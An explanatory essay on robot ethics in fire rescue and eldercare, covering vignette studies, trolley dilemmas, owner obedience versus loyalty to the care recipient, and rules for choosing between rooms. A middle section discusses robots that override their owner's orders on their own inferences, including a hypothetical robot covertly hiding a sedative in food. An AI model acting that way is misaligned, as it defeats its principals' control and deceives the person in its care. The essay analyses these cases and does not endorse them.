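# What people expect of robots that must choose between people or between their owner and others

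## The choices robots may face and how people's expectations are studied

Robots in fires, collapsed buildings and the homes of old people work near people who could be hurt, and sometimes a robot can help one person only by leaving another worse off. For more than a decade, psychologists and roboticists have asked the public what a robot should do in such situations, mostly by having people judge short stories. Two imagined cases illustrate most of the issues.

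In the first scenario, a fire service sends a robot into a burning apartment block. There are people in two rooms at opposite ends of a corridor, and the ceiling will hold only long enough for the robot to reach one room. Nobody outside can instruct it in time. The people in the rooms can vary: one person against three, a child against an adult, or a resident against a trapped firefighter.

In the second case, a woman buys an eldercare robot for her father, who lives alone. One evening she tells it to give him a sedative that he has refused. On another evening she tells it to keep a neighbour away from the door, by force if necessary. The robot can obey, refuse, or try something in between, such as phoning a nurse.

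The care case involves three roles that are easy to confuse. The daughter is the owner, meaning the person who bought or controls the robot. Her father is the care recipient, the person the robot looks after. The neighbour is a third party, someone the robot affects who is neither owner nor care recipient. Often one person fills two of the roles, as when a retired man buys a robot for himself, and then many of the conflicts disappear. In the fire case, the fire service is the owner and everyone in the two rooms is a third party, so a robot built to be loyal to its owner or care recipient would have no such person in either room.

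### What rescue and care robots do in 2026

Both cases are still hypothetical, the fire case more so than the care case. Hyundai has donated four unmanned vehicles to fire stations in South Korea. They go in ahead of the crews, spray water and send back live video. A person operates the vehicle remotely, according to Response.jp's *ヒョンデ、消防士の安全を守る無人消防ロボット開発…6輪インホイールモーター装備* (2026). New Atlas' *Hyundai's firefighting robots lead the way into burning buildings* calls the vehicles autonomous, but the autonomy it describes is a driving aid that monitors the terrain. Crews outside use the video to see where survivors may be trapped and then make their plan, according to Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first*.

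Dong-Ilbo's *소방관 옆 든든한 동료 될 ‘무인 소방로봇’* (2026) describes a February 2026 demonstration in which the Seoul fire service came a little closer to the two-room case. A four-legged robot with a thermal camera walked through smoke to a staff member playing a stranded citizen, who followed its light and recorded voice to safety. It then searched for others and found someone lying unconscious. It shared the camera picture, and firefighters came in and carried the person out. A robot that finds people one after another finds some sooner than others, so its search route favours some people even if nobody thinks of the route as a moral choice.

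Under Korea's plans, people will still make the larger decisions. Kim Yeon-sang, who heads the National Fire Research Institute, told Jung (2026), in *Korea looks to AI, drones, robots to make firefighting safer*, that drones and robots will collect information, AI will analyse it, and commanders will get what they need to judge the situation. The institute has gathered more than 50,000 data samples to train software that detects victims. Much of the work does not involve choosing between people. Jhoo (2026) reported in *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after battery facility blaze* that, after a fire at a military battery store in August 2026, an inflatable "vine robot" inspected a building that firefighters had been unable to enter for nearly two weeks because roughly 210,000 unexploded lithium batteries were still inside.

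Earthquake rescue follows the same pattern. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University took three snake-shaped robots to Venezuela after the earthquakes of June 2026. A human steered each one with a video-game controller while software coordinated the segments of its body, according to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*. Chaco Prensa's *Así son los robots serpiente que se usan para buscar sobrevivientes* (2026) describes one building where search dogs had found no survivors but infrared cameras had pointed to a possible presence. The robot crawled about five metres into a gap and showed that nobody was there, living or dead. The people running the operation used such findings to decide where to concentrate the search. Although they made the decision, a mistaken finding that a gap was empty could have led to a death, as could a wrong choice of room.

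Care robots mostly do tasks that are unlikely to involve a life-or-death choice. *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of humanoid robots with older people. The robots provided social interaction in 23 studies, cognitive training in 15 and help with physical activity in 11. Emergency assistance, the function most likely to involve such a choice, appeared in one. Of the 55 studies that gave a duration, 30 lasted a week or less, so little is known about what happens when an older person lives with a robot for years. In care homes, robots tend to report to staff. *Robôs cuidadores*, an article by Chen for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes a robot in Jiangsu province that reminds carers to turn bedridden residents and alerts medical staff to an unusual heart rate. Chen writes that fully autonomous humanoids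 that cook, clean and give complete care are still far off.

The second case starts to look realistic in the home. The American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that it does only basic chores alone, and that a company employee takes over remotely for anything harder at the user's request. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner can also steer the robot from anywhere in the world, with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. A daughter who bought one for her father could move its hands in his kitchen from another city. If she hurt him that way, few people would ask what the robot should have done, because she would be the one acting. That question arises when she gives the robot an order and leaves it to carry it out.

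An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts physically without a person directing each step, though it may still take orders. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, count a robot as fully autonomous even when a human has set its task, as long as the robot handles every action needed to complete it. They also note that other researchers recommend less autonomous robots for tasks that need a clear chain of accountability, so that blame can go to the right person.

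Designers also have intermediate options. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes one in which the robot suggests an activity and waits for the user's explicit agreement, and another in which it announces what it is doing and continues unless the user objects. Either could settle the matter of the sedative if it were clear whether "the user" is the daughter, who paid for the robot and gave the instruction, or her father, who would have to swallow the pill.

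### Two meanings of "expect"

A predictive expectation is a belief about what a robot will do, while a normative expectation is a demand about what it ought to do. People are surprised when a robot violates a predictive expectation, and they blame someone when it violates a normative one.

What people think a robot will do can easily differ from what they think it should do. The neighbour in the care case may feel sure that the robot will obey the daughter because she owns it, but also believe that it ought to refuse. If the robot then shoves him off the doorstep, he will be angry but not surprised. Other people assume that no manufacturer would sell a robot able to push a person, and have never thought about whether pushing could be justified.

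Survey wording determines whether researchers measure predictions or norms. "What would the robot do?" asks for a prediction, and "What should the robot do?" asks for a norm. "What do you expect the robot to do?" could be asking for either, so answers to it are weak evidence for any view about how robots should behave.

### Judging robots in short stories

Researchers cannot endanger people in a real fire to study whom others want a robot to save, and current robots could not make that choice anyway. Researchers usually run vignette studies instead, experiments in which people read a short story and rate what the character did. They write several versions of the story that differ in one detail, give each version to a different group and compare the ratings. If the groups are alike and only that detail has changed, it probably explains any difference in the ratings.

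In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle presented a typical dilemma to 199 people recruited online. In a coal mine, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting a rail switch. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. If the agent turns the switch, the train will go onto a side rail and kill a lone miner, who is wearing a headset to block the noise of a power tool. Hitting him will slow the train enough for the four to live. Some participants then read that the agent diverted the train, and others read that it did not. After giving their judgments, they considered the same events with the other agent. The design tests for a human-robot asymmetry, which is any difference in how people judge the same act by a human and by a robot.

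Researchers also use vignettes about care robots. In one from *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* (Wasielewska, 2021), a robot is bringing an elderly man his medicine from the pharmacy when a group of boys attacks it to steal the medicine. The robot hits one boy and pushes another, and the rest run away. Readers rate how right the robot's actions were on a six-point scale and explain why. The care recipient's interests conflict with the safety of third parties, as they can in the second case, but here the third parties attacked first.

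The researcher's question matters as much as the story. Suppose the fire robot passes a room with one person in it, reaches a room with three, and the one dies. If asked whether it was *permissible* to go to the three, participants have to judge whether any rule forbade it, and they may well answer that either room was permissible. If asked what the robot *should* have done, they have to favour an option, and someone who has just allowed both may still prefer one. Scheutz and Malle point out that standard dilemma experiments ask only which options are acceptable or which the participant would choose. They also asked whether the act the agent actually performed was morally *wrong*, yes or no, and how much *blame* the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 100.

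Blame depends not only on the act but also on what the agent knew, whether it could have done otherwise and what its reasons were. If a faulty sensor had shown the room with three people as empty and the robot had gone to the one person instead, a reader could call the choice wrong and still not blame the robot. Scheutz and Malle cite the philosopher Byron Williston for the stronger claim that an agent in a true dilemma may do wrong and yet should not be blamed. A reader who thinks a machine cannot bear blame may instead blame the robot's owner or manufacturer. So one study can find that most people call an act permissible while another finds that most would blame the agent for it, and both can be correct.

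One limit of vignettes is that they present outcomes as certain, whereas a real robot in smoke would have to act on probabilities. Words like "advanced" and "state-of-the-art" also leave each reader to imagine a different machine. Small choices of wording may affect the answers too. Scheutz and Malle observe that they used the phrases "can be saved" and "would survive" for the four miners, which stresses lives gained over lives lost. And a stranger rating a story for a small payment has nothing at stake, unlike the family of whoever was in the other room. Vignettes are therefore much better for comparing how much blame different versions of a story draw than for establishing what share of the public would accept a given robot.

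### The trolley dilemma and its vocabulary

The mine story is a variant of the trolley dilemma, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a harsher version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

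The same number of people die in the switch and bridge cases. At the switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would still live if the side track were empty. On the bridge, the plan depends on the man's body stopping the trolley. Many philosophers think it is worse to use a person as a means, and experimenters have to decide which structure their story will have. Scheutz and Malle deliberately chose the means version, which is why the train in their story slows down when it hits the lone miner.

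In this research, a utilitarian choice is the option that saves more lives. A deontological choice is the option that follows a rule, such as the rule against killing, even if more people die. Both terms come from broader ethical theories. Utilitarianism, for example, judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, but a person can choose to save more lives without accepting that theory. The labels describe the option a person picked, and we can infer little from them about the person's reasoning.

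Trolley stories also bear only indirectly on the two cases, because they fit neither one exactly. The fire robot fails to save someone but does not kill anyone, so a rule against killing gives it no guidance. A person who dislikes counting lives would have to appeal to some other rule, such as going to the nearest room or drawing lots. In the care case, the numbers may not matter, because the robot must choose between obeying the daughter and avoiding harm to one man, with no larger group to rescue. Stories about orders and refusals are better evidence for that case.

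### Asimov's laws

Many people come to these stories with a picture of robot ethics already in mind, usually from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). Asimov's First Law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Second says that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third that it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Under this ranking, the robot would refuse to shove the neighbour, because avoiding injury outranks obedience, and would go into the fire, because its own survival comes last. The ranking doesn't settle which of the two rooms the robot should choose, because a human comes to harm through its inaction either way. The film *I, Robot* (2004) builds a drowning scene on such a choice. Wasielewska argues that films like this one helped the laws shape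 what society expects of robots. In her own questionnaire, she deliberately leaves out the ranking and gives each law a separate story, so the results can show what people think of each law but not whether they accept Asimov's order.

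## The case for obeying the owner and the case for loyalty to the person cared for

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a prominent defender of the view that robots should serve their owners, thinks a machine cannot owe anyone anything, even the obedience that Asimov's Second Law requires. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that even the idea of "obeying" implies a moral agent, and in her view a robot is no more a moral agent than a car is. She bases her case for the owner on responsibility for what the robot does, whereas the case for loyalty to the person cared for is based on that person's dependence on it.

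### Robots as servants

Bryson (2010) argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that "Robots should be servants you own." She has since dropped the slogan in the title. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone would take it to mean that robots are not human, but now thinks nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

Bryson argues that whatever a robot does goes back to some human decision, because people design, build, buy and run robots and set their goals, either directly or by deciding how they will learn. When a tool causes damage, we ordinarily blame the operator, or the manufacturer if the tool was faulty, and she sees no reason to treat robots differently. She compares excusing these people by blaming the robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, and ignoring the chain of command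 that created the conditions they worked in. For readers who dislike the idea of having servants, she suggests thinking of the robot as an extension of its owner's mind, since its only goals come from the owner.

In the eldercare case, this makes the daughter responsible for what the robot does. If she orders it to give her father the sedative he has refused, she is as responsible as if she had given it to him herself. The same is true if the robot shoves the neighbour. She cannot claim the decision was the robot's, as she might if it evaluated each order and sometimes acted on its own judgment.

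But knowing whom to blame does not help a man who has already swallowed the pill. A paid carer told to drug someone against his will might refuse or call a doctor, and replacing the carer with an obedient machine removes that check. In the experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The instructions were about cheating, so the result is only indirect evidence about physical harm.

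Bryson can reply that she never asked for unconditional compliance. She writes of "machines operated correctly within the limits we set for them", and those limits can be strict. She was one of 14 people behind a British set of rules for designers and users, first published in 2011. According to Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) in *Principles of robotics*, robots are simply tools, but people should design and operate them to comply with existing law and fundamental rights. They give the example of a robot that monitors a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. They say designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's right to privacy and to control their own life, for instance by refusing treatment. The sedative is a treatment the father has refused, so a robot built on these principles should presumably not give it to him, even though his daughter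 owns the robot.

That reply succeeds, but it concedes a lot. A limit that the manufacturer builds in also applies to the owner, so the daughter no longer has final authority. The remaining claim is about responsibility, and someone could accept it while building a robot that refuses many orders.

### Orders and what the owner wants

Owners also give orders that do not serve their own purposes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out mathematically when a robot serves its owner better by departing from the order. In their model a human knows how much she values each feature of an outcome, and the robot does not. In each round she orders an action, and the robot then chooses whether to follow the order. She usually orders something good by her own lights but sometimes slips:

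probability of ordering action *a* ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

She almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and her orders are random when it is very large. A blindly obedient robot does whatever she orders. An inferring robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she values, then takes the best action according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues use the term "autonomy advantage" for how much better the inferring robot is expected to do than the obedient one.

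If a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, and makes the best possible use of those orders to infer what she wants, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys. It can always carry out the order, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to serve her better. The two robots behave identically only if she never makes mistakes. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot's advantage grew as it received more orders, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. When the person made more mistakes, the eventual advantage was larger, but the robot took longer to learn from her orders.

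A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose the robot can set the father's bedroom to 17, 20 or 23 degrees, and its model of the daughter contains only one feature, warmth. Under that model, she should order 23 if she likes warmth and 17 if she dislikes it, and 20 is never the single best choice. The robot therefore treats an order for 20 as a mistake, however often she repeats it. But she chose 20 because her father sleeps best at that temperature, which the model leaves out. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and they still did better than blindly obedient ones.

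Milli and colleagues therefore prefer models with too many features to models with too few. They also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model could explain each one. If the model failed to explain too many of them, the robot kept obeying. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

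None of this shows how the robot should treat the father or the neighbour, because the model contains only one human, the daughter, and the robot's reward is the same as hers. An order is a mistake only if it fails to serve her preferences. If she wants her father asleep so that she can have a quiet evening, ordering the sedative is not a mistake. A robot that understood her perfectly might even hide the pill in his soup. His wishes and the neighbour's safety count only as far as she cares about them.

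Adding people to the model brings new difficulties. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, and noted that people may mislead it about what they want. A follow-up with the same title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn enough of their rewards through it. A frail man who relies on the robot for most things may not meet that condition. Someone must also decide whether to include the neighbour's payoffs in the sum.

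### Putting the care recipient first

Tom Sorell, who also helped to write the British principles, and the medical ethicist Heather Draper put the older person's wishes first. They worked on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail, isolated people. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, propose that such a robot should promote six values:

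- **Autonomy:** setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them.
- **Independence:** carrying out those goals without needing other people's permission, help or resources.
- **Enablement:** having the means to realise one's choices.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain and harm readily.
- **Privacy:** pursuing one's goals unobserved.
- **Social connectedness:** regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

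Sorell and Draper argue that when autonomy and safety conflict, "autonomy, not safety, should normally be the ruling value in carebot design". An old person, they say, is no less an adult than a middle-aged one. We let a forgetful or clumsy 45-year-old make his own mistakes, and in their view age alone is no reason to treat an old man differently. If he would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame, he should be able to switch off the robot's reminders. If a pipe bursts, the robot may cut off the water, but it should then ask him, not an outsider, what to do next.

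Autonomy has limits in this scheme. A robot should not drop its user from a balcony on request, because it normally could not tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. It may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. It may also decline tasks that he could reasonably do for himself, especially if he agreed to that when the robot arrived.

If the father can make his own decisions, the robot should not give him the sedative he has refused. His daughter may worry about him and do exhausting work on his behalf, but Sorell and Draper generally put the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule an older person. They restrict their framework to people with nearly complete cognitive functioning, so it does not settle whether the father's refusal should stand if he has advanced dementia.

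The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe starts from the needs of the person receiving care. *Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) introduced a design method for healthcare robots, and *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) extended it to other service robots. The method draws on care ethics, a tradition that begins with people's relationships, roles and responsibilities. It uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, in which someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it, and finds out from the recipient how well the care worked. The corresponding virtues are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

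Van Wynsberghe defines a need as something a person must have to survive or be well, so a person needs water but only wants beer. The recipient has to take an active part because needs differ between people and change over time. In the sedative case, a designer following this approach would ask why the father is awake, since he might be in pain or might have slept all afternoon. His refusal would be evidence about what he needs but would not settle the question, whereas for Sorell and Draper it nearly does. The designer would also compare the household before and after the robot's arrival, including whether the daughter still notices how her father is doing.

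Critics doubt that this is enough to guide a machine. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* argues that care ethics is unsuitable for humanoid care robots, partly because its founders offered a perspective to start theorising from rather than a theory ready for use. According to *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, robots detect signals but lack the moral attentiveness that Tronto describes, which includes recognising that another person's need makes a claim on you. Van Wynsberghe can answer that she addresses designers and users, and that a robot may simply help a human carer to be more attentive. This reply answers the objection about attentiveness better than the one about guidance. There is also little practical evidence. According to the 2024 paper *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, no known empirical study had followed her method.

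### Nurses, guardians and lawyers

Some professionals already serve people who are not the ones paying them. A nurse looks after the patient even when a relative pays the bill, and would need a better reason than the relative's request to give a drug that a competent patient had refused. A nurse doesn't always do what the patient says either. Sorell and Draper observe that human carers have their own ideas about how much help to give, so a robot modelled on a nurse will sometimes resist its user, while one modelled on a servant will not. The comparison fails where the nurse uses judgment. She can talk to the patient, assess whether he understands the decision, and be held professionally accountable if she gets it wrong. A robot may be unable to make that assessment, and it cannot be held accountable in the same way.

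If the father can no longer make his own decisions, many legal systems let a court appoint a guardian to make them for him, and the court may well choose the daughter. The robot would then have a reason to follow her instructions regardless of who bought it. But buying a robot does not give it a guardian's authority, which comes from a legal process and can be challenged. Treating the robot itself as the guardian of a man who can still decide would take away the autonomy that Sorell and Draper want to protect.

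Lawyers are the model for loyalty to one side. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, cite the duties of doctors, therapists and lawyers to argue that AI assistants should put their users' interests first. They suggest that a machine could be even more loyal than a lawyer, since it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. But in court the opposing party usually has a lawyer too, and a judge keeps both lawyers within the rules. A neighbour who meets a robot on its owner's doorstep has no lawyer, and no judge is there to restrain the robot.

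All three comparisons also misplace the duty if they assign it to the machine. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the law of fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest, to companies that make AI assistants. A fiduciary duty arises when one party has undertaken to act for another and has discretion over central interests that the other cannot adequately protect. A company can give that undertaking by designing a system that expresses concern and invites reliance. The resulting duties fall on whoever controls the system.

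This offers perhaps the best argument for loyalty to the father regardless of who paid. If the robot greets him every morning and asks how he slept, its maker is inviting him to rely on it, even if his daughter paid for it. The argument extends Lange's, which mainly concerns conflicts between users and developers and leaves conflicts between users for later work.

### When the owner and the care recipient disagree

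If the father buys the robot for himself, the two views mostly give the same answers. They differ when the daughter owns it. Neither view reliably protects the neighbour, for example if the father wants to store old newspapers in the shared stairwell, where they would block the neighbour's escape in a fire.

| Situation | Robot that obeys its owner | Robot loyal to the care recipient |
|---|---|---|
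| The father owns the robot and refuses the sedative | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| The daughter owns the robot and orders the sedative; the father, who has capacity, refuses | Gives it, unless a built-in limit forbids it | Withholds it |
| The daughter owns the robot and wants the neighbour kept out by force; the father enjoys his visits | Uses force, unless a built-in limit forbids it | Lets him in |
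| The father wants the newspapers in the stairwell; the daughter, who owns the robot, forbids it | Leaves the stairwell clear | Stacks them there, unless a built-in limit forbids it |

The stairwell is the hardest case for loyalty. Sorell and Draper's six values all concern the older person's life, and none covers the neighbour's safety. But the argument behind them is that old people should have the same freedoms as other adults, and other adults are not free to block a neighbour's way out of a burning building. Letting the father make his own mistakes is much easier to defend when he is the one who bears the consequences.

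Aguirre and colleagues discuss a version of the same problem, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user has accidentally arranged to dine with both his wife and the secretary-general on the same evening, so his loyal assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own values, including his consideration for other people. The user might set how much other people's interests count, above a required minimum, or a more sophisticated assistant might learn this from his decisions, within some hard ethical limits. This works well for a considerate user, but a father who detests his neighbour would teach the robot to give the neighbour as little weight as the limits allow. Aguirre and colleagues concede that their scheme would not restrain bad actors, and they expect new legal and social norms to deal with them. In the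 stairwell, the neighbour's protection would have to come from the minimum, the hard limits or the law. None of these comes from loyalty, much as Bryson's legal limits don't come from the owner's wishes.

Setting the minimum is difficult. Hardly anyone would let the father block a fire escape, but many people would let him play his television loudly enough to annoy the man next door. The daughter also keeps some power as the owner even if the robot never takes an order from her, because she can stop paying for it or send it back. Her father would then lose both its help and its loyalty.

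## The case for protecting everyone equally and the case for leaving the choice to people

So far, only the law and a robot's built-in limits have protected the neighbour in the care case. If robots should protect everyone equally, his safety counts as much as the owner's, and a robot acting among strangers may not give its owner's life extra weight. This view is hard to turn into a rule for choosing a room, which is one reason other people think no robot should make the choice at all.

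### Equal claims on a rescuer

Public rescue services already work on the principle of equal protection. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher Taurek (1977) imagines a Coast Guard captain with the only evacuation ship near an erupting volcano. Most of the islanders are at the north end and a handful are at the south. Even if the captain has friends in the south, people would think it a breach of duty to fetch them first, because the ship is a public resource and every islander has an equal claim on it. A fire service's robot is also a public resource, so if the fire chief's brother is in one of the two rooms, he has no better claim on it than anyone else in the building.

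Medical triage, deciding whom to help first when there is not enough help for everyone, supports the same conclusion. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* describes a 2025 system in which flying and ground robots search a mock disaster for casualties and assess their injuries, so that the worst hurt can be treated first. The ranking depends on the injuries, not on who owns the robots.

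The argument for equal protection is weaker for a robot that someone has bought for himself. Taurek thinks that if a private citizen took his own boat south to fetch people dear to him, few would accuse him of violating a duty. The owner of a private robot could claim the same freedom, especially when his own life is at stake. It is less clear whether the robot shares that freedom. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, argues that permission to put yourself first is "agent-relative", meaning that it belongs to the person who would bear the loss and not to a bystander with nothing to lose. If the robot is an extension of its owner, as Bryson suggests, the owner is saving himself with his own tool, but if it is more like a bystander, it has no reason to prefer him. The case for equal protection is therefore firm for the fire service's robot but disputed for the daughter's.

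### Taurek's coin

Taurek denies that giving everyone equal weight means saving the larger group. He imagines having a supply of a drug that six strangers will die without. One needs the whole supply and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each of the six a fifty-fifty chance. He would still flip it if there were fifty people on one side.

Taurek has two main arguments. One begins with David, the man who needs the whole supply of the drug. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek infers that anyone else who owned the drug could give it to David, and therefore that nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have a special obligation to them.

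The other argument is that losses to different people do not add up. When someone says it is worse for five people to die than one, Taurek asks for whom it is worse. Each of the five stands to lose his own life, as does David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, five in one room and one in another, Taurek would save the five because together they are worth five times as much to him. He refuses to value people that way because he is concerned with what each death means to the person who dies.

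Parfit rejects both arguments. David may keep his drug because he would die without it, whereas an outsider would lose nothing by saving the five. On adding up suffering, Parfit points out that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, and that Taurek accepts this use of "more". If fifty people have one headache each, the total suffering is about the same. No single person feels all of it, but someone who has fifty headaches one after another doesn't feel them all at once either.

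Taurek could still deny that a sum spread over many people matters morally, so Zach Barnett's *Save the Five* argues for the same conclusion without adding anything up. Six strangers are on two islands. A die roll determined which one is alone on the small island, and the rescuers do not know the result. A plan to save the first stranger only if she is on the small island gives her a one in six chance of rescue, while a plan to save her only if she is on the big island gives her a five in six chance. Choosing the second plan for her changes nobody else's chances, so the rescuers should choose it. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, and the six choices together amount to sending the ship to the big island.

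Taurek's defenders can reply that this argument works only while nobody knows which island each person is on. Barnett asks what the rescuers would have to learn for the duty to lapse. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in alphabetical order would hardly end the duty, and neither would seeing her photograph. Knowing a great deal about everyone's life might, but rescuers of strangers seldom have such knowledge, and a robot detecting body heat through smoke certainly would not.

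I find one difficulty left over, and Taurek anticipated it.

People often know in advance which group they will be in. Taurek's southern islanders know that the ship will always go north under a policy of saving the larger number, so they have little reason to see the policy as fair to them. A man who lives alone is in much the same position if his fire service adopts this policy for its robot, because he will usually be in the room with fewer people. Barnett assumes that the rescuers' knowledge is what matters. That seems right for a single rescue, but it will not fully satisfy a man who has to help pay for the robot and knows he will usually be in the smaller group.

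Some philosophers take a middle position. Rob Lawlor's *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* holds that the number of people saved matters, but that tossing a coin can matter more than saving slightly more people, as with groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001. Another proposal, which Barnett attributes to Jens Timmermann, is a lottery in which each person holds one ticket. In a choice between saving five people and saving David, the five would have a five-in-six chance of rescue and David would have a one-in-six chance.

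### Five rules for two rooms

These disputes matter more when the chances of survival differ. Suppose a resident's robot can reach only one of two rooms, and anyone in the other room will die. Room A holds the robot's owner and one other person, each with a 40% chance of surviving if the robot gets there. Room B holds one person with a 90% chance. Going to A gives 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 expected survivors, and going to B gives 0.9.

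| Rule | Where the robot goes | Survival chance of each person in A | Survival chance of the person in B | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the most people | A | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Maximise expected survivors | B | 0% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Toss a coin | A or B, 50% each | 20% | 45% | 0.85 |
| Hold a lottery weighted by numbers | A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | 27% | 30% | 0.83 |
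| Put the owner first | A | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |

Two of the rules send the robot to A, one because the owner is there and the other because the robot can reach the most people there. An observer who saw the robot enter A could not tell which rule it was following. If the owner were in B instead, the owner-first rule would send the robot to B, while the other rule would still send it to A.

The coin toss gives everyone the same chance of being reached, but not of surviving. In Taurek's drug case these chances are the same because the drug always works. To equalise survival here, a designer would have to send the robot to A about 69% of the time, which would give each of the three people a roughly 28% chance of surviving. The weighted lottery happens to come close to this.

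Barnett's reasoning supports sending the robot to B. If the three people did not know which of them was in which room, each would have a two-in-three chance of being in A. Always sending the robot to A would give each person a 27% chance of survival (2/3 × 40%), and always sending it to B would give each 30% (1/3 × 90%). All three would therefore do better with the rule that maximises expected survivors.

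That rule has its own problem with equality. If the two people in A have poor chances because they are old or ill, a robot following it will often pass over old and ill people, who can foresee this as easily as the southern islanders could. The result also depends on small differences in the estimates. If each person in A had a 46% chance instead of 40%, the expected number of survivors there would be 0.92, and the robot would go to A.

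### A robot that tried to save both

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a physical version of the two-room problem with small wheeled robots in an arena about two metres wide. The floor had a virtual square hole. They tested a robot called A, which knew where the hole was. Other robots, which stood in for humans, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it.

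Every half second, software on a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 actions A could take next. For each action, it estimated what would happen to A and the others over the next ten seconds and scored the danger. In the team's example, 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. If A turns left, it scores 0 but the human scores 10. If A turns right, it bumps into the human and both score 4. A chose the action that was least dangerous for the human, so in this example it would turn right. If the human would be equally safe whatever A did, A chose the action that was safest for itself.

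With one stand-in human, A succeeded every time. It drove into the other robot's path, and the other robot's collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The team then added a second stand-in human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield gives the results of 33 runs:

- A saved both robots in 3 runs.
- It saved one in 16 runs.
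- It saved neither in 14 runs, or 42%.

In the failures, A had time to save one robot, but it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one, and ran out of time. Winfield calls this dithering, though he later admitted to a reader that he had used "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence" in writing that the robot changed its mind. Nothing in the software favoured either robot, and it restarted its calculation twice a second. When A did save one, it was often because slight differences in starting position or timing had led it to detect that robot's danger first.

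The team had deliberately left out a rule for choosing. Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide on such a rule, and also wanted to see how the robot would handle an evenly balanced dilemma. The experiment shows that equal concern without a way to break ties can be worse than any of the five rules above, though it is more than a decade old and doesn't show how well a modern robot would perform. A coin toss would have solved the problem if the robot stuck to the result. Another reader of the blog pointed out that in Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and does not reconsider.

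### Keeping the decision with people

Winfield left the choice of rule to ethicists, while other critics want people to keep the decision itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, oppose building robots that reason about moral questions without a person's input at the time. One of the people they criticize is Matthias Scheutz, who helped design the mine dilemma. Scheutz argues that robots need moral competence because almost any everyday situation can turn into one where a robot's action or inaction harms someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this reasoning would also apply to factory robots, and even to kettles if harm includes the misuse of personal data.

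They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, but we train it to be safe and don't ask it to reason about ethics. They also cite Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the operator makes the decision. Where a machine might hurt people, they recommend the usual remedies of adding safety features or restricting where people may use it. They also propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

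Their examples show that a machine can be useful in an emergency without deciding anything. But Corti has an operator on the call who can make the decisions. The robot in the corridor has to go one way or the other, and safety features don't determine which.

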